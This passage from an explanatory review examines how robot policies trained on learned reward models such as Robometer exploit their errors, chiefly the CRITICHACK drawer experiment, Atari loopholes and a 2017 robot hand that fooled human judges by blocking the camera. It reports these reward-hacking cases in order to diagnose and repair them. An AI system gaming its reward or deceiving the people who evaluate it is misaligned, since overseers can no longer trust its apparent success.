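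The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this would happen on a real arm. The agents trained for 50 million steps, whereas the arm trained with Robometer practised for 45 minutes and had far less time to find loopholes. A robot also usually starts with a policy learned by imitation, so its behaviour begins close to what the reward model covers. All three games are hard to explore, so the results may not apply to easier tasks. The labels were probably synthetic, since only the experiments with synthetic labels had several training runs to choose the best from. Unlike a program that reads the game score, a person watching a robot can be fooled by a loophole.

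### What robot reward models get wrong

A robot reward model is easier to exploit if it already gives high scores to bad runs. Tian and colleagues tested three models on runs from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at several sites try out robot policies and score each run from 0 to 100. ReWiND learns about failure from rewound videos, GVL uses a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score the frames, and RoboDopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge progress. The models agreed with people on about three quarters of pairs of runs for pick-and-place tasks but did little better than guessing on tool use.

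Accuracy fell gradually as the tasks became harder to judge, to a little over 60% for pouring and for turning objects. In one pouring run, nuts fell outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Tian and colleagues ranked the runs by summing their rewards over time. With a progress score, this favours slower runs, which may have caused some of the errors.

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures. Text and images from the web contain plenty of bad examples, but a robot failure takes time to produce and can damage hardware. Laboratories that train by imitation also discard the failures they record. They want these laboratories to publish the failures that already occur during debugging and normal use, rather than cause new accidents on purpose.

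To support this, they gave GVL three kinds of negative examples in its instructions, without retraining it. Text descriptions of common failures, summarised from the evaluators' comments, made little or no difference. Adding images from real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see, but didn't help with tool use. The third kind also included a score for every moment of the failed run, which raised accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. They got these scores by asking GVL to score a pair of runs ten times and keeping an answer that agreed with the human preference.

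A recording of a failure therefore seems much more useful than a description of one, and for subtle failures the model also needs the time at which the run went wrong. However, the negative examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they might help less on a new task. Tian and colleagues also didn't train any policies with the improved scores.

The survey by Guoqiang Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a larger set of models. They tested the models on failed runs in which the robot made the right motions without the right effect, or broke a condition in the instruction. Some models scored at least half of these runs as high as a typical completed run. Vision-language models detected dropped objects much more often than misplaced ones, probably because a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Robometer was one of the better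 models and gave few of the failed runs such high scores.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested what happens when a robot policy trains on Robometer. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. They called a run a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and didn't complete the task.

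They started with a diffusion policy trained by imitation, which succeeded in 17.2% of simulated runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 runs on a frozen reward. As a control, they trained other copies of the same policy on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five training runs for each of the first two rewards and three for each of the others.

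| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on the reward model Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 13. The success rate also rose, from 17% to 27%, so an engineer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that the reward model was working. The published recipe adds Robometer's progress score at each step and ends a run when it passes the model's success test. In a related set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that test, compared with 73% of real successes.

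Only the reward differed between the first two rows, and a repeat with three more training runs for each gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues also kept the videos the same but changed the instruction. When the instruction was to open the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. When it was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. Robometer's scores therefore distinguished between kinds of task but not between drawers, and RoboReward's had the same problem.

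They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per kind of policy. The imitated policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. The 14.2-point difference has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward.

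### Why success and failure rose together

Suppose training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitated policy $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by $\alpha$. The best policy then makes each run $\xi$ more or less frequent according to its learned return:

$$\pi(\xi) \propto \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{\hat R(\xi)/\alpha}.$$

If the penalty is strong, a type of run becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than the average of all the imitated policy's runs, even if successful runs score higher still.

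In most of the imitated policy's failures, the robot achieved very little and got a low score. The table below applies the formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives roughly the right overall amount of change, and assigns every run the average score for its type. The 0.18 follows from the other averages Luo and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share after, calculated | Share after, measured |
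|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The formula multiplies the three shares by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4, then rescales them to add up to 100%. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer runs both grow, and the share of other failures shrinks. The training method limited the size of each update instead of using this exact penalty, so the formula is only an approximation.

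The same mixture made Robometer look accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But about five in six failures were the low-scoring kind, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91% of the time. It ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The problem didn't show up in the distance from the imitated policy either. At the end of training, the Robometer policies had moved 2.46 nats per decision from where they started (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the control policies 2.33. This divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and opening the wrong drawer more often takes about as much change as opening the right one more often. The imitated policy already opened the wrong drawer in one run out of seven, so the reward can do harm before the robot learns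 any new behaviour.

When training optimizes the reward more strongly, success can fall as well. In another version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into movements. In one training run on Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The selector had chosen the sequences with the highest scores, and most of those opened the wrong drawer. A check on the success rate would catch this more familiar kind of reward hacking.

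### Predicting the problem and repairing the reward

The explanation depends only on runs of the imitated policy, so an engineer can check for the problem before training. The robot runs the imitated policy, someone labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the reward model scores all of them. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. On a physical robot, a person could label the runs from video.

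On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run. In a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block, the imitated policy chose between two cubes mostly by their position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one position, and Luo and colleagues predicted trouble only if the wrong cube was there. With the wrong cube, which was nearly red, in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, training eliminated wrong stacks. A good result with a reward model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the same task in a slightly different layout.

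The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training in seven of them. But someone has to think of the type of failure first, and the imitated policy has to produce some examples of it. The check could not have predicted the shove in the coffee example, and it might have missed the Atari loopholes.

Their repair works in simulation and needs no labels. After each run, the program copies the final state, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back where it started, so they show no progress. This reduced wrong-object failures to the level seen with the true reward on both tasks. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% with no wrong stacks. On the physical arm, the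 policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help.

The repair can hide damage in tasks like the coffee delivery. If the instruction names only the cup and the arm knocks over the laptop, the program would put the laptop back in place, and the reward model would have no evidence of the damage. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward when any unnamed object moved, but this failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers. The repair also needs a simulator that can restore objects, so it can't be used when the robot trains entirely in the real world.

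### Fresh comparisons in each round

Continued labelling is the defence with the best evidence in Atari, but people can correct only what they see. If 2% of runs exploit the reward and a teacher compares ten random pairs, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 runs shows the problem. Once a quarter of runs exploit it, the chance is over 99%. People therefore tend to correct the behaviour after training has made it common. In Atari the delay wastes some computing time, but a robot arm could spill coffee before anyone corrects it.

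The wrong-drawer error would have been easier to catch. It occurred in 14% of runs before any training, so ten random pairs of runs would include at least one example about 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues kept their rewards frozen and collected no human comparisons, so nobody knows how many comparisons it would take to correct Robometer's scores.

Labeling time depends on the length of the runs. Under the full Atari schedule, the annotator gave about 53 labels in the first round and about 5 in the last. All 6,800 labels took only around nine hours because the clips lasted less than two seconds. If a robot run takes 20 seconds and a person watches both runs in each pair, 50 comparisons take 33 minutes. Twenty such rounds would take 11 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. Watching all 5,040 runs from one of the drawer experiments would take 28 hours at 20 seconds each.

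The person can also be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged from a screen whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded this behaviour further. A second camera would help, but people would have more to watch.

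### Collecting failures

Recorded failures take less human time than labelling every round, because one collection can serve many policies, but they have to be the right failures. Robometer's training data included failed runs and videos paired with the instruction for a different task, yet it still couldn't tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which a robot does the right action to the wrong object in the same scene. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, VLAC-Cut, which was trained on failures and recoveries, was the best of the specialised models at detecting lost progress from a single camera. It still gave half or more of the failed runs described above a score typical of success.

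Failures from the policy's own training seem to be more useful. In another experiment on the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 384 labelled runs. Three quarters of these came from policies at various stages of earlier training, including some that had trained on learned rewards. They then used the classifier as the reward for training a second starting policy. Robometer had raised that policy's wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. With the classifier, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase. Adding Robometer to the classifier didn't improve results further.

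This is probably the robot experiment closest to a loop that keeps updating its reward, though the classifier stayed frozen during the final training. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person could label 384 runs in a little over two hours at 20 seconds each. The classifier works for only one task, so each new task would need its own labels.

### Keeping the policy close, or using the reward less

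Limiting how far the policy moves during training reduces the number of reward errors it can exploit. In the coffee table example, a policy that stayed near the demonstrations would never shove the cup. The limit can't help if the imitated policy already does the wrong thing. With the second starting policy, a quarter of the way through training under Robometer, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1. By the end, failures of this kind had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4. Stopping at the quarter mark would have prevented most of the added failures but also lost most of the gain in success.

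The selector experiment shows the problem more clearly. Choosing among 24 noise sequences can move the policy by at most $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$ nats over a whole run, and the selectors trained on Robometer moved it by about 2.1 nats on average. The fully trained policies moved more than that at each of 75 decisions per run, yet the selectors opened the wrong drawer far more often. Even a small change in the policy does a lot of damage if it mainly increases the behaviour that the reward model overrates.

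An engineer could also use the reward model only to pick out good runs, and then clone those. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it, and they find the best current models good enough for this kind of filtering. In their test, the tenth of runs that Robometer ranked highest contained about twice the share of completed runs as a random selection. But filtering can fail on particular tasks. Among nearly 21,000 drawer runs from the second starting policy and its successors, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, and cloning those runs would have taught the robot to open the wrong drawer.

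### Subtracting for uncertainty

A learner could lower the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. One common way is to train several reward models and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from their average score:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(s) = \bar r(s) - k\,\sigma(s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and $k$ sets the degree of caution. If five reward models gave the shove scores of 10, 4, 12, 1 and 8, the average would be 7 and the standard deviation 4. With $k = 1$, the cautious score is 3, and the robot would go back to delivering the cup.

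Comparing reward models reveals errors only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Robometer and RoboReward come from different groups and use different training methods, but both gave wrong-drawer runs almost the same average score as successes, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Tian and colleagues object more generally that without bad runs in the data, there is very little from which to estimate how often a bad run gets a high score. Liang and colleagues also found that none of the 27 models they tested had a way to report that the camera view was insufficient. When a video showed nothing of the task, most models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

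Caution also penalises good new behaviour. In Breakout, Bayesian REX gave its best policy a very low pessimistic estimate until Brown and colleagues ranked one of that policy's runs against the others. A cautious learner would have rejected the policy, so the robot may still need someone to judge its new behaviour before it can tell whether it has improved or is exploiting the reward.
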